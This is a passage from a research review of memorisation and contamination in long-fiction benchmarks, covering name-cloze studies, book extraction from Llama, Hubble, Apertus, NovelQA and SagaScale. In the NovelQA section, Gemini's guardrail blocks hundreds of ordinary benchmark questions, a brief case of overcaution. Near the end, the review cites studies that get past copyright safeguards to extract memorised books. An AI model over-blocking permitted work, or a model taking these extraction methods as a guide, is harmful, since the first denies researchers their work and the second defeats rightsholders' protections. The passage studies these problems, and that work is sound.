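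The result for story time is much less clear. The difference between 0.50 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.72) and 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.59) was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared fifths instead of tenths. If familiarity helps with this task, it may help only with the best-known books.

The two tasks differ in what a model can recall. Suppose the passage describes Elizabeth Bennet's walk across the fields to visit her sick sister in *Pride and Prejudice*. The novel's publication year, 1813, is the same for every passage and appears on thousands of web pages, so a model only has to identify the book. How long the walk takes is specific to this passage, and few people have ever written it down, so the model has to infer it from what Elizabeth does. Knowing the rest of the novel might help a little, for example by indicating how quickly its scenes usually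 move.

How much a model's memory of a book adds to its benchmark score probably depends on the question as well as on the book's fame. "Who killed Roger Ackroyd?" resembles the dating task, whereas SQuALITY's question about the equipment in "Tolliver's Orbit" is closer to the story-time task.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, and the researchers could not give GPT-4 some books and withhold others. Popular books may also differ from unpopular ones in period, genre or style, any of which could make a passage easier or harder to interpret. This is a bigger problem for the story-time result than for dating, where the near-perfect scores on famous books are hard to explain without memory. With so few passages, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on story time.

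### Newer models and famous books

Models later than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also recognise famous novels easily. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested models on passages from 20 well-known novels, ten of them in the public domain. They balanced the names across characters because common names such as "Alice" had made the 2023 test easier. Part of the 98 per cent score on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* may therefore reflect how often "Alice" was the right answer.

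Even with balanced names, GPT-4o scored 38.6 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B 33.1 per cent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.5 per cent. On books published in 2024, the models scored close to zero, probably because those books were not in their training data.

GPT-4o did far better when Srivastava and colleagues left the names in and asked it for the title and author. It gave them correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, from passages averaging about 65 tokens. Leaving the title out of the prompt, as Fu and colleagues did when they asked for summaries of the full text, therefore does little to stop a model from recognising a classic. Hiding the character's name helps more, reducing correct identifications across all the models from 63.8 to 33.6 per cent.

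In 2026, models from different developers still predicted the same old texts most accurately. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave 56 models short fragments of 37 famous texts and asked for the next word. The texts included *Alice*, *Moby-Dick*, *Frankenstein*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When Nikolić ranked the texts by each model's accuracy, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.906. For four obscure recent works it was 0.428, although chance can easily change a ranking of only four texts.

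Larger models generally predicted the famous texts better. The relationship was close enough for Nikolić to estimate a model's size from its accuracy, with an error of less than a factor of two for the 19 open models used to check the method. But newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-5.4's estimated size was similar to GPT-4o's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was the largest of any commercial model.

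### Newer models and obscure books

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025), a much larger name-cloze study, suggests that access to the full text matters most for books that few people discuss. It covered 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, the collection of pirated books. GPT-4o averaged 11 per cent, Claude 3 Haiku 14 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 16 per cent. These scores are not comparable with the 2023 scores, because the researchers also hid the names of places and organisations, and most of the books were non-fiction.

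Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 could be misleading, since those in the collection might be more popular. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on Books3 containing far more books from some years than from others, especially 2011 to 2020. They assumed that models would do better on books from those years only because more of them were in the collection. On that basis, they estimated that inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, and that of Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model by 1.0 to 1.3 points. They found no measurable effect for the smaller Llama model.

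The effect was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads. A model can learn about a popular book from summaries and quotations, but its only source for an unpopular one may be the book itself. For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which the researchers found puzzling. Their method also assumes that a book's publication year affects the results only through Books3. This is questionable because the newest books have had less time to appear in any source of training data.

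If the same is true of old fiction, adding a forgotten Victorian novel to a training corpus will affect a benchmark more than adding another copy of *Dracula*.

Jia and Nagaraj describe name-cloze accuracy as a measure of model performance. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* objects that recalling a hidden name is a narrow skill, and that a test of memorisation should not be relabelled as a test of general performance. The story-time experiment supports this objection, since GPT-4 was not reliably better at interpreting passages from books whose character names it knew.

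*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models can imitate writers from 1831 to 1930, provides more direct evidence on obscure old books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues took a random selection from Harvard's Institutional Books, removed well-known and often-quoted authors, and added works from under-represented groups. To check for memorisation, they chose 16 books containing names that a reader could not work out from the context. They hid 60 of these names in 100-word passages and tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. None of the 240 answers was correct.

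The true success rate could still be around 1 per cent, given the number of attempts. Underwood and colleagues therefore ran an easier, multiple-choice version to look for signs of weaker memorisation. They found no relationship between how well a model guessed the names in a book and how well it answered the benchmark's questions about that book (correlation −0.014). For these books, at least, memorisation does not seem to have affected the scores.

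The gap between famous and obscure books has evidently persisted, although none of these studies gave a 2026 model the same test on both kinds of old novel. Models may also become familiar with the obscure books. Underwood and colleagues published only a sample of their questions to protect the rest, but developers can train on the collection that contains the books. They argue that it is too late to keep a historical test set truly secret, and that researchers should instead be able to exclude particular volumes from training.

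Fame also seems to matter when models identify a text's author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the most capable models can name the person who wrote a text but have more trouble with less-known authors. A model might do this from style alone, so naming the author does not show that it has seen the text.

Name cloze has become a routine check for new benchmarks. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of how models play fictional characters, used it with four other tests on 20 short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese scripts. In the other four, six models had to identify each work from its opening, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending and say what they knew about the title. The researchers reviewed every suspicious answer by hand and found no sign that a model remembered any of the texts. They replaced one story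 because its characters' names were too easy to guess for name cloze to show whether a model knew it.

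## Llama and Hubble: how much text models retain, and what repetition does

Name cloze asks a model for a single word. A more demanding test gives the model part of a book and checks whether it can continue word for word. Success shows that the model has retained the text, but people mean several things when they say that a model remembers a novel. In the case of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a model might be able to:

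- recite the book, for example by continuing its opening sentence about Alice sitting by her sister on the bank
- say what happens in it, for example that the Knave of Hearts stands trial for stealing some tarts
- answer a new question about it, such as how often Alice has changed size by the time the trial begins.

A model may have any of these abilities without the others. Most people who know how *Frankenstein* ends could not recite a sentence of it. Benchmark scores depend mainly on knowing plots and answering questions, but most experiments measure recitation, because a program can check it against the book.

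### Thirty-two old books and Llama 3

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested how much of 32 English books from Project Gutenberg Meta's Llama 3 models could reproduce. They chose the books by popularity, measured by the number of ratings on Goodreads, and by whether Project Gutenberg had added them before or after December 2023, when the models' training data ended. They cut the first 2,000 and last 5,000 tokens of each book, which contain licences and contents pages, and then worked through the rest:

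1. They gave the model 500 consecutive tokens.
2. The model generated the next 30 tokens, always choosing the likeliest.
3. They compared these with the 30 tokens that actually came next.
4. They moved forward 30 tokens and repeated the process until the end of the book.

This took 41,363 prompts. The main measure was Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct tokens that two passages share by the number that appear in either. If each passage has 30 distinct tokens and they share 20, the similarity is 20/40, or 0.5. The measure ignores word order, and even unrelated passages score above zero because they share commas and common words.

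The researchers first tested nine of the books on the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had not yet trained to act as an assistant. *Alice* had a median similarity of 1, so the model produced exactly the right set of tokens for at least half of the prompts. *The Time Machine*, *Peter Pan*, *Ethics* and *The First Book of Adam and Eve* all scored above 0.4. The other four scored below 0.2. Project Gutenberg added two of these after the cutoff, while the other two, *Rosin the Beau* and *Science and Medieval Thought*, were added before it but had only two Goodreads ratings between them.

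The assistant version of the same model scored close to zero on all nine books. Ma and colleagues then gave it a little extra training on passages from 43 other Gutenberg books. Its scores rose for the same five books, to about 0.9 for *Alice*, and stayed low for the other four. The extra training included none of the nine books, so the model must already have retained the text it now produced.

When the team ran this retrained version on all 32 books, the correlation between a book's popularity and its median similarity was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95, *Alice* 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. But popularity is only a rough guide. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had 344 ratings, compared with more than 400,000 for *Alice*, yet it was among the five books that the base model reproduced well.

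The five books that Project Gutenberg added after the cutoff all had low scores, and Ma and colleagues concluded that very probably none had been in the training data, but the scores are weaker evidence than this suggests. Four of the five had fewer than about ten ratings, so their obscurity could explain the low scores just as well as their dates. A book that is new to Project Gutenberg may also have been online elsewhere for years, for example as a library scan. *Rosin the Beau* was on Project Gutenberg before the cutoff and scored no better than the late additions, so a low score cannot distinguish a book that was missing from the training data from one that was included but that the model retained little of.

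### Extraction probabilities across books and models

A model can produce different text each time it answers the same prompt, so whether it recites a passage is partly a matter of chance. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated how likely a model was to recite each passage. They split passages of 100 tokens in half, supplied the first half, and calculated the probability *p* that the model would produce the second half exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given everything before it:

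*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

Even if every *q* is 0.9, the probability *p* of getting all 50 tokens right is only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if *p* was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average *q* of about 0.87. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within the second half of at least one extractable passage.

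Llama models were tested on four novels and other books published in 2025, after their training data ended, to check that a model could not reach the threshold by luck. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, all the remaining passages had a probability below 10⁻¹³ per cent.

They then applied the method to 14 models and 200 books from Books3, half of them chosen at random. Most models had memorised very little of most books, but the amount varied greatly between books and between models. The table shows the coverage of two novels, J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter book and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, at three stricter thresholds.

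| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

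All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both novels. Given only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the entire book, with some help at the chapter breaks. It had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3 could be extracted from it. A developer could therefore truthfully report a very low average rate of memorisation for a model that can reproduce a novel used in a benchmark.

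Models of similar size also retained different amounts of the same book. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally retained more than older ones of the same size, although Meta had trained all of them on Books3. Books3 consists mostly of recent books, so these percentages don't carry over to Victorian fiction, but a benchmark of old novels could well also mix books that a model has memorised with books it hasn't.

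### Inserting passages a known number of times

*Hubble* describes an experiment that can separate the effect of having many copies of a book from the effect of its fame, which studies of existing models cannot easily do. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems trained pairs of models from scratch on the same web text, and inserted extra material into the training data of one model in each pair. The eight main models covered every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the insertions.

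The insertions included 1,000-character passages from popular Gutenberg books (more than 5,000 downloads) and unpopular ones (fewer than 100). The team randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed web pages that contained the same material, so they knew how often it appeared in the training text. The insertions made up less than 0.1 per cent of that text.

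The researchers chose at random which passages to insert in the training data, so the comparison avoids the differences in period or style that may have helped Meeus and colleagues' classifier. They tried to tell inserted passages from withheld ones using only the probability that the model gave to the text. In the table, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models had trained on 500 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the researchers inserted its questions too.

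| Times inserted | Unpopular books, 1B model | Unpopular books, 8B model | MMLU questions, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy of a passage left almost no detectable trace, while 64 copies left an unmistakable one in the larger model. The effect of repetition also depended on how much other text the model had trained on. With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker for nearly all the inserted material in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. Commercial models train on far more text than this, which should weaken the trace of a single Gutenberg copy, but they are also much larger, which should strengthen it. The experiment does not show which effect is stronger.

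When books had the same number of copies in the training data, their popularity made no noticeable difference to how much the 1B models memorised and only a slight difference for the 8B models. The researchers had expected a larger gap, because web pages are more likely to discuss popular books. An obscure novel would presumably be about as easy to memorise as *Alice* if developers repeated it as often. But the test measured how well models retained the wording of short passages, and a model could still learn a book's plot from discussion of it.

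To study timing, the team trained six more 1B models and inserted the material during only part of the training. The finished models did not retain material that appeared only in the first quarter, but they retained more when it appeared only in the last quarter than when the same copies were spread across the whole run. The order of training data may therefore matter for benchmarks. For example, the final phase of Comma's training included wikis but not Project Gutenberg, which would tend to favour retention of plot summaries over the novels themselves.

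### What contaminated test questions did

*Hubble* also inserted items from seven test sets into the training data, in most cases with their correct answers. This comes closest to test-item contamination in a fiction benchmark, although none of the tests concerned books. For models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting an item once was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests: PopQA, which asks for facts, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense.

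The benefit hardly extended beyond the inserted questions. On questions from the same test sets that the team had withheld, the contaminated models generally did no better than the clean ones, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, they did worse. That test consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, such as these:

- Anna lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had a spare one. (Anna)
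- Anna lent Beth an umbrella because ___ had forgotten hers. (Beth)

The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, presumably because they had learned to associate the wording with a name instead of working out which name fit. They also failed to transfer answers between formats. When the researchers inserted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as fill-in-the-blank questions, more repetitions could lower accuracy.

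The team also inserted reworded versions of MMLU questions and tested the models on the originals, where they scored no better than chance. This is weak evidence that rewording a benchmark's questions protects it against leaked copies. The models had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a clean 8B model trained on that much text scored just 28 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model this weak may be unable to use an answer it has seen, while a stronger one might recognise a question despite the rewording. If rewording does work in general, the corrections that Bonomo and colleagues made to NarrativeQA would also have helped protect it against leaked copies.

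These results suggest that if a fiction benchmark's questions leaked into training data, a model would score higher on those questions without getting better at reading other stories. If QuALITY's public development questions and private test questions are equally difficult, a high score on the first set and a much lower one on the second would fit this pattern.

### Gutenberg passages in a larger model

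Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities, is the largest model trained on inserted Gutenberg passages. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest *Hubble* run. The researchers inserted passages between 1 and 128 times, then gave the models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original.

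Repetition had almost no effect. The 70B model's ROUGE-L score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.178 for passages that were not in its training data and 0.188 for those that appeared there 128 times. Two unrelated Gutenberg passages score about 0.18 against each other.

This does not contradict *Hubble*, because the Apertus team deliberately trained the models not to recite. Training normally adjusts a model according to how well it predicts every token. The team used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of this calculation, so the model is not trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, its predictions for these tokens are guesses, and its output soon departs from the original.

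Some of the same researchers had already run a similar experiment with ordinary training. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2 per cent of them from Project Gutenberg. For each number of repetitions from 1 to 128, they used 500 different passages of 8,192 tokens. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage.

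After 128 repetitions, the 8B model reproduced 8,000 tokens without error from 248 of the 500 passages, a length greater than the average QuALITY story. It did so for 131 passages after 64 repetitions and for 46 after 32. No model reproduced more than 50 tokens of any passage repeated fewer than eight times in training. The smaller models reproduced much less. After 128 repetitions, the 3B model reached 8,000 tokens on only three passages, and the 1B model on none. Repetition therefore strongly increases verbatim reproduction under ordinary training, as in *Hubble*, but nobody has run the same controlled test without Goldfish loss at the scale of Apertus.

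Even Goldfish loss failed on the most famous texts. Apertus largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. Goldfish loss had prevented memorisation of text repeated 128 times in identical form, but these works appear all over the web with different line breaks and spacing. The method chooses which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before them, so it skips the same tokens in identical copies but different ones when the line breaks change. The model can then learn from one copy the tokens it missed in another.

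Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found a hint that the timing of insertion might have a different effect at this scale. Among the passages that Apertus retained best, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens left stronger traces than those inserted in the next 3 trillion, the opposite of what one would expect from *Hubble*. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, however, so the researchers treat this as a possibility to investigate.

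### Why a failure to recite proves little

Apertus was trained on some passages 128 times but could not reproduce them verbatim. A tester without access to its training data might have concluded that it had not been trained on them. Ordinary models can also fail to reproduce text from their training data.

A prompt may fail to draw out memorised text because it starts in the wrong place. Xu and colleagues found that recitation fell sharply when the prompt began slightly after the start of a passage, even for passages that the model could recite at length from the start. Longer prompts only partly made up for the difference. These passages always began at the start of the context window during training, so the effect may be weaker for a novel whose copies a developer has split at different points.

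Short prompts may also understate how much text a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. A model that receives a whole novel has far more text to prompt its memory than one that receives only a question, so a closed-book test could underestimate how much the model can recall when it is given the book.

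Exact recitation is an insensitive measure of memorisation. In *Hubble*, the 8B model assigned significantly higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had seen four times than to unseen ones, but showed an increase in exact recitation only at 16 repetitions.

Finally, developers train assistants not to reproduce books, as the near-zero scores of the Llama 3.1 assistant suggest. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish models that avoid reciting from models that cannot recite. They asked for quotations from 20 popular books in copyright and 20 in the public domain, and counted only passages longer than 160 characters. A model that reproduces little from either group may be bad at reciting, but one that reproduces much more from the public-domain books is probably avoiding the copyrighted ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were among the models with the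 clearest difference. Asked for a quotation from Louise Hay's *You Can Heal Your Life*, GPT-4 declined because the book was in copyright, and offered to summarise it.

Later work supports this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training can make leading commercial models reproduce memorised book text, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the recovery of a few entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Long, exact recitation is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but its absence doesn't rule that out, because the text may have appeared too few times or the test may not have brought out what the model had retained.

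### From the text to the answers

The experiments with Gutenberg passages measured only how well the models retained wording, so they cannot show how many questions in NarrativeQA or QuALITY a model could answer from memory. The best evidence on that comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that Llama 3 8B learned to answer QuALITY's questions from generated discussion of the texts, but not from the texts themselves.

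*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, explains that the researchers chose the number of repetitions, and the amount of ordinary web text to mix in, by testing which settings gave the best accuracy on some of QuALITY's questions. The original texts were of little use even under the best settings they found, so too little repetition probably doesn't explain the poor result.

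Yang and colleagues also had a language model rephrase the texts repeatedly, which helped at first, but further rephrasings soon added little. The discussions worked better because they connected the people, places and ideas in a story in many ways. The researchers point out that models often learn a fact only in the form they saw it in. A model trained on the sentence "The murderer of Roger Ackroyd is Dr Sheppard" may fail when someone asks whom Dr Sheppard murdered. A century of reviews and study guides will have stated the connection in both directions.

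*Hubble* offers some support from a different kind of text, short biographies of invented people. The team inserted these into the training data either as exact copies or in many different wordings, then tested whether the models could pick out facts such as a person's birthplace or university. When the prompt contained the rest of the biography, exact copies worked better, with 100 per cent accuracy for the 8B model against 89 per cent for the reworded versions. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the 8B model did better after training on the reworded versions. This advantage depended on model size and the type of test, and the 1B model could not produce the facts in its own words after training on reworded biographies.

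A question about a novel is like the prompt that contains only a name, because it rarely repeats the wording of the relevant passage. To answer it, a model needs the kind of knowledge that comes from many different accounts of the same events. This would explain how GPT-4 could contain a good deal of information about a book it did not quote. It also suggests that a single Gutenberg copy of a forgotten story poses little threat to a benchmark, at least for models as small as these. No one has published an experiment that inserts a whole novel into a large model's training data and then tests the model with new questions about the story.

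## NovelQA and SagaScale: whole novels and closed-book tests

Researchers who can't control a model's training data can still ask it new questions about a novel, with and without the text, and compare the scores. NovelQA used this comparison to measure how much models already knew about its novels. SagaScale went further and removed every question that any of four models could answer without the book.

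### How students wrote NovelQA's questions

NovelQA has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. A team from Westlake University and several other institutions released it in 2024 and published the final version of the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Project Gutenberg supplied 65 public-domain novels, which are the subject of 1,640 questions. The team bought the other 24 novels, which are in copyright and are the subject of 665 questions, for variety and not as a precaution against contamination. The 2024 *NovelQA* preprint explains that the team wanted a range of periods and genres, and that some newer, popular novels are still in copyright.

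The question writers were mostly students of English literature at Chinese universities. They chose novels they had already read, so the team did not have to pay for reading time, and typically wrote 20 to 30 questions on each at $1.11 to $1.39 per question. The project cost about $3,500, or roughly $1.50 for each question kept, compared with $9.10 for QuALITY, whose texts are far shorter. Lower wages and lighter checking explain some of the difference. The drawback is that literature students have mostly read widely studied novels, which have the most study guides.

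To make the questions harder, the team tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 beforehand, looking for weaknesses both in reading long texts and in what the models remembered about novels. The models tended to fail when an answer depended on several chapters, or on a detail that had nothing to do with the main theme. The team turned these weaknesses into templates, which the students used for about half of the questions. Some examples are:

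- How many times has a certain character done a certain thing?
- In which chapter is there a sentence with the same meaning as this one?
- What are three other names for this character?
- Who is this minor character, who appears only once?

Two questions about *Les Misérables* show why such details matter. The first is how Jean Valjean and Ultime Fauchelevent are related. They are the same man under two names, as study guides explain. The second is how many candles Madame Magloire lit when Valjean last dined with the bishop. Few people have reason to write about that, so a model is more likely to need the novel to answer it.

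Three of the researchers checked the questions and kept 79.4 per cent. GPT-4 wrote three wrong options for each question, and the team reviewed these options. Researchers can therefore use NovelQA as a multiple-choice test or with free answers. In the final set, 35 per cent of the questions need information from several parts of a novel and 22 per cent concern minor details. One in five is about how often something happens.

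The NovelQA team published the questions but not the answers, and an online system marks the answers that researchers submit. This protects the benchmark against test-item contamination, but it does not prevent models from being trained on the novels or on commentary about them.

### What GPT-4 knew without the novels

In the closed-book test, the team gave four models the questions and the titles of the novels. GPT-4 graded the free-form answers, and its grades closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 800. All scores in the table are percentages.

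| Model | Multiple choice, with novel | Multiple choice, without | Free answers, with novel | Free answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 46.9 | 34.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 22.4 |
| InternLM2-Chat-20B | 49.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 15.5 |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B | 43.5 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 14.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.9 | not reported | 62.3 | not reported |
| Human readers | 97.0 | not tested | 90.0 | not tested |

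GPT-4's multiple-choice score was only 11 points higher with the novel than without it. (The paper reports a drop of 9.06 points, which doesn't match its main results.) The free answers are better evidence of memory, because a model can't pick them from a list or use clues in the wording of the options. Without the novel, GPT-4 still answered about a third of these questions correctly, although the team had designed many of them around gaps in its knowledge. The team concluded that models had inevitably seen such well-known novels in training and had retained some of the content. It reported only overall closed-book scores, so it is unclear whether questions made from the templates were harder to answer from memory than the rest.

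Even when GPT-4 was given the novel, it correctly answered some questions whose evidence it could hardly have read. Its context window held 128,000 tokens, so the team cut off the ends of longer books. About a quarter of the passages that support the answers come after the first 100,000 tokens of a novel, and nearly three quarters of those come after 130,000, beyond what GPT-4 received. Yet GPT-4 correctly answered 59 per cent of the multiple-choice questions with evidence after 100,000 tokens, close to its closed-book score for the whole benchmark. Some of these questions also had evidence earlier in the book, and the part GPT-4 received may have helped it guess, but many of the correct answers probably came from memory.

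### Why copyright status is a poor test of contamination

A higher score on NovelQA's 65 public-domain novels than on its copyrighted ones might seem to show how much models gain from books that anyone may copy. The paper does not report this comparison, but the online system gives one score for the public-domain novels and another for all the novels, from which anyone can work out the score for the copyrighted ones. A model that scored 70 per cent on the public-domain questions and 68 per cent overall would have scored about 63 per cent on the copyrighted questions.

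Such a gap would be weak evidence about contamination. Models have trained on many copyrighted novels, through collections such as Books3, and on reviews and study guides that discuss others. NovelQA includes Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, which is still in copyright in the United States, though its solution is at least as well known as the plot of most Victorian novels. In the name-cloze tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 did about as well on science fiction and fantasy from 1928 to 2017 as on novels from before 1923, so fame and genre evidently matter as well as copyright.

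Older prose may also be harder to follow, which would lower the scores on public-domain novels and could hide an advantage from memory. Students wrote questions about the books they chose, and nobody matched the two sets for difficulty.

Copyright guardrails, which Hicke and colleagues wanted to avoid, may also make commercial models respond differently to the two groups. When the NovelQA team tried to test Gemini 1.5, the system blocked 816 questions about 29 novels for unknown reasons. These included 14 copyrighted novels, more than half of that group, and 15 of the 65 public-domain novels. The team left Gemini out of its results. Counting blocked questions as wrong would have made Gemini appear much better on public-domain novels than on copyrighted ones.

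A more informative comparison would match novels in the two groups for fame, length and period, and test models on both groups, with and without the text. Few outsiders could run it on NovelQA, because the team can't distribute the copyrighted books. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, could use only 60 novels, with 1,526 questions. The online system gave them zero for every novel they lacked, so they had to leave those novels out of their results.

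### From a Wikipedia page to a SagaScale question

Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated the questions for *SagaScale* automatically, then tried to remove the contaminated ones. The benchmark covers 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. Some are in the public domain, mostly from Project Gutenberg, and others are in copyright. Each novel needed an informative page on Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

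One of the published questions asks what allows Toad to escape after he confesses to the engine driver in Kenneth Grahame's *The Wind in the Willows*. The answer is that the train passes through a tunnel. Like the other questions, it went through these steps:

1. The researchers split the novel's encyclopedia page into sections. A language model discarded sections about matters such as film adaptations or critical opinion, and kept summaries of the plot and characters.
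2. A model broke each remaining section into points of one or two sentences. A search program then found the three passages in the novel that best matched each point.
3. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, received the section and the passages and wrote a question with a short answer. Its instructions were to combine information from different passages or from different parts of one passage.
4. A version of GPT-4o with web access looked for evidence that the answer was correct. The researchers kept the question only if it found some.
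5. A model picked out the keywords in the question, and the researchers counted the Google results for them. They dropped questions with less than 0.01 per cent as many results as the top question about the same novel.
6. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each tried to answer the question from the novel's title alone. If any of them succeeded, the researchers removed it.

The Toad question was kept, although the paper prints it under the title *Oliver Twist*. If the four models were given the same wrong title, the question would have been harder to answer from memory.

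The encyclopedia page serves the same purpose as the summaries in NarrativeQA, since it lets a model generate questions about events that are far apart in the book. Adding passages from the novel should make the questions more detailed, and the web check should catch some of the encyclopedia's errors. Du and colleagues examined 100 of the finished questions by hand and found that all of them could be answered from the novels and 95 had no factual errors.

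The Google search was meant to remove questions that no ordinary reader would ask. It removed, for example, a question about which direction travellers must take between two places in William Morris's *The Roots of the Mountains*, but kept one about how many children Dr Holmes has in *Mrs Dalloway*.

However, these two checks favour questions that are risky for a benchmark in the long run, because later models may well learn the answers from the web. Each surviving question has an answer that GPT-4o could confirm online, and its keywords appear on a fair number of pages. The closed-book test then removes questions that four models could answer from memory in 2025. Most of the remaining answers were already online, but those models had not learned them or could not recall them.

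### What survived the filters

DeepSeek-R1 generated 11,584 questions, and 1,124 of them, just under 10 per cent, passed every filter. Du and colleagues say the closed-book test removed most of the others, but they don't give a figure for each filter. About 8 per cent of the English questions passed, compared with 13 per cent of the Chinese ones. The models may have answered a larger share of the English questions from memory, but the web checks could also have worked differently in the two languages.

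The number of surviving questions varies greatly between novels. *Jane Eyre* has one and *Pride and Prejudice* has two, while Ann Radcliffe's *The Mysteries of Udolpho* and Charlotte Brontë's *Villette* each have 21, even though *Villette* is by the same author as *Jane Eyre* and about as long. Fame may explain the low counts, but some obscure novels also have just one question, perhaps because their encyclopedia pages are short or the web check found little to confirm the answers. The paper doesn't report how many questions each novel started with.

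Du and colleagues then ran a new closed-book test on the 1,124 that remained, and also tested the models with the full text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last column covers only questions about novels that fit into a model's context window, so its scores for different models are not always based on the same books.

| Model | Used in the filter | Without the novel | Full text, all questions | Full text, novels that fit |
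|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 10.4 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | no | 5.2 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 4.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | yes | 10.0 | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| o1 | no | 11.7 | 14.5 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 7.3 | 7.8 | 53.3 |

OpenAI's o1 had the highest closed-book score, 11.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score with the full text, 79.6 per cent. Novels that were too long counted as failures, which explains why some models scored very low on the full set. o1 often gave its answer in the wrong format, so its score of 51.7 per cent probably understates its reading comprehension.

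Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about 117 of the surviving questions without the text, although the researchers had already removed every question it got right during filtering. The model may have missed an answer on one attempt and found it on another, or the grader may have accepted an answer it had previously rejected. Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 per cent when it answered directly and 10.0 per cent when it reasoned first, so recall also depends on how researchers run the model. Asking each model several times during filtering, with reasoning, would remove more questions that it can answer from memory, as well as more that it guesses correctly.

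### What filtering costs

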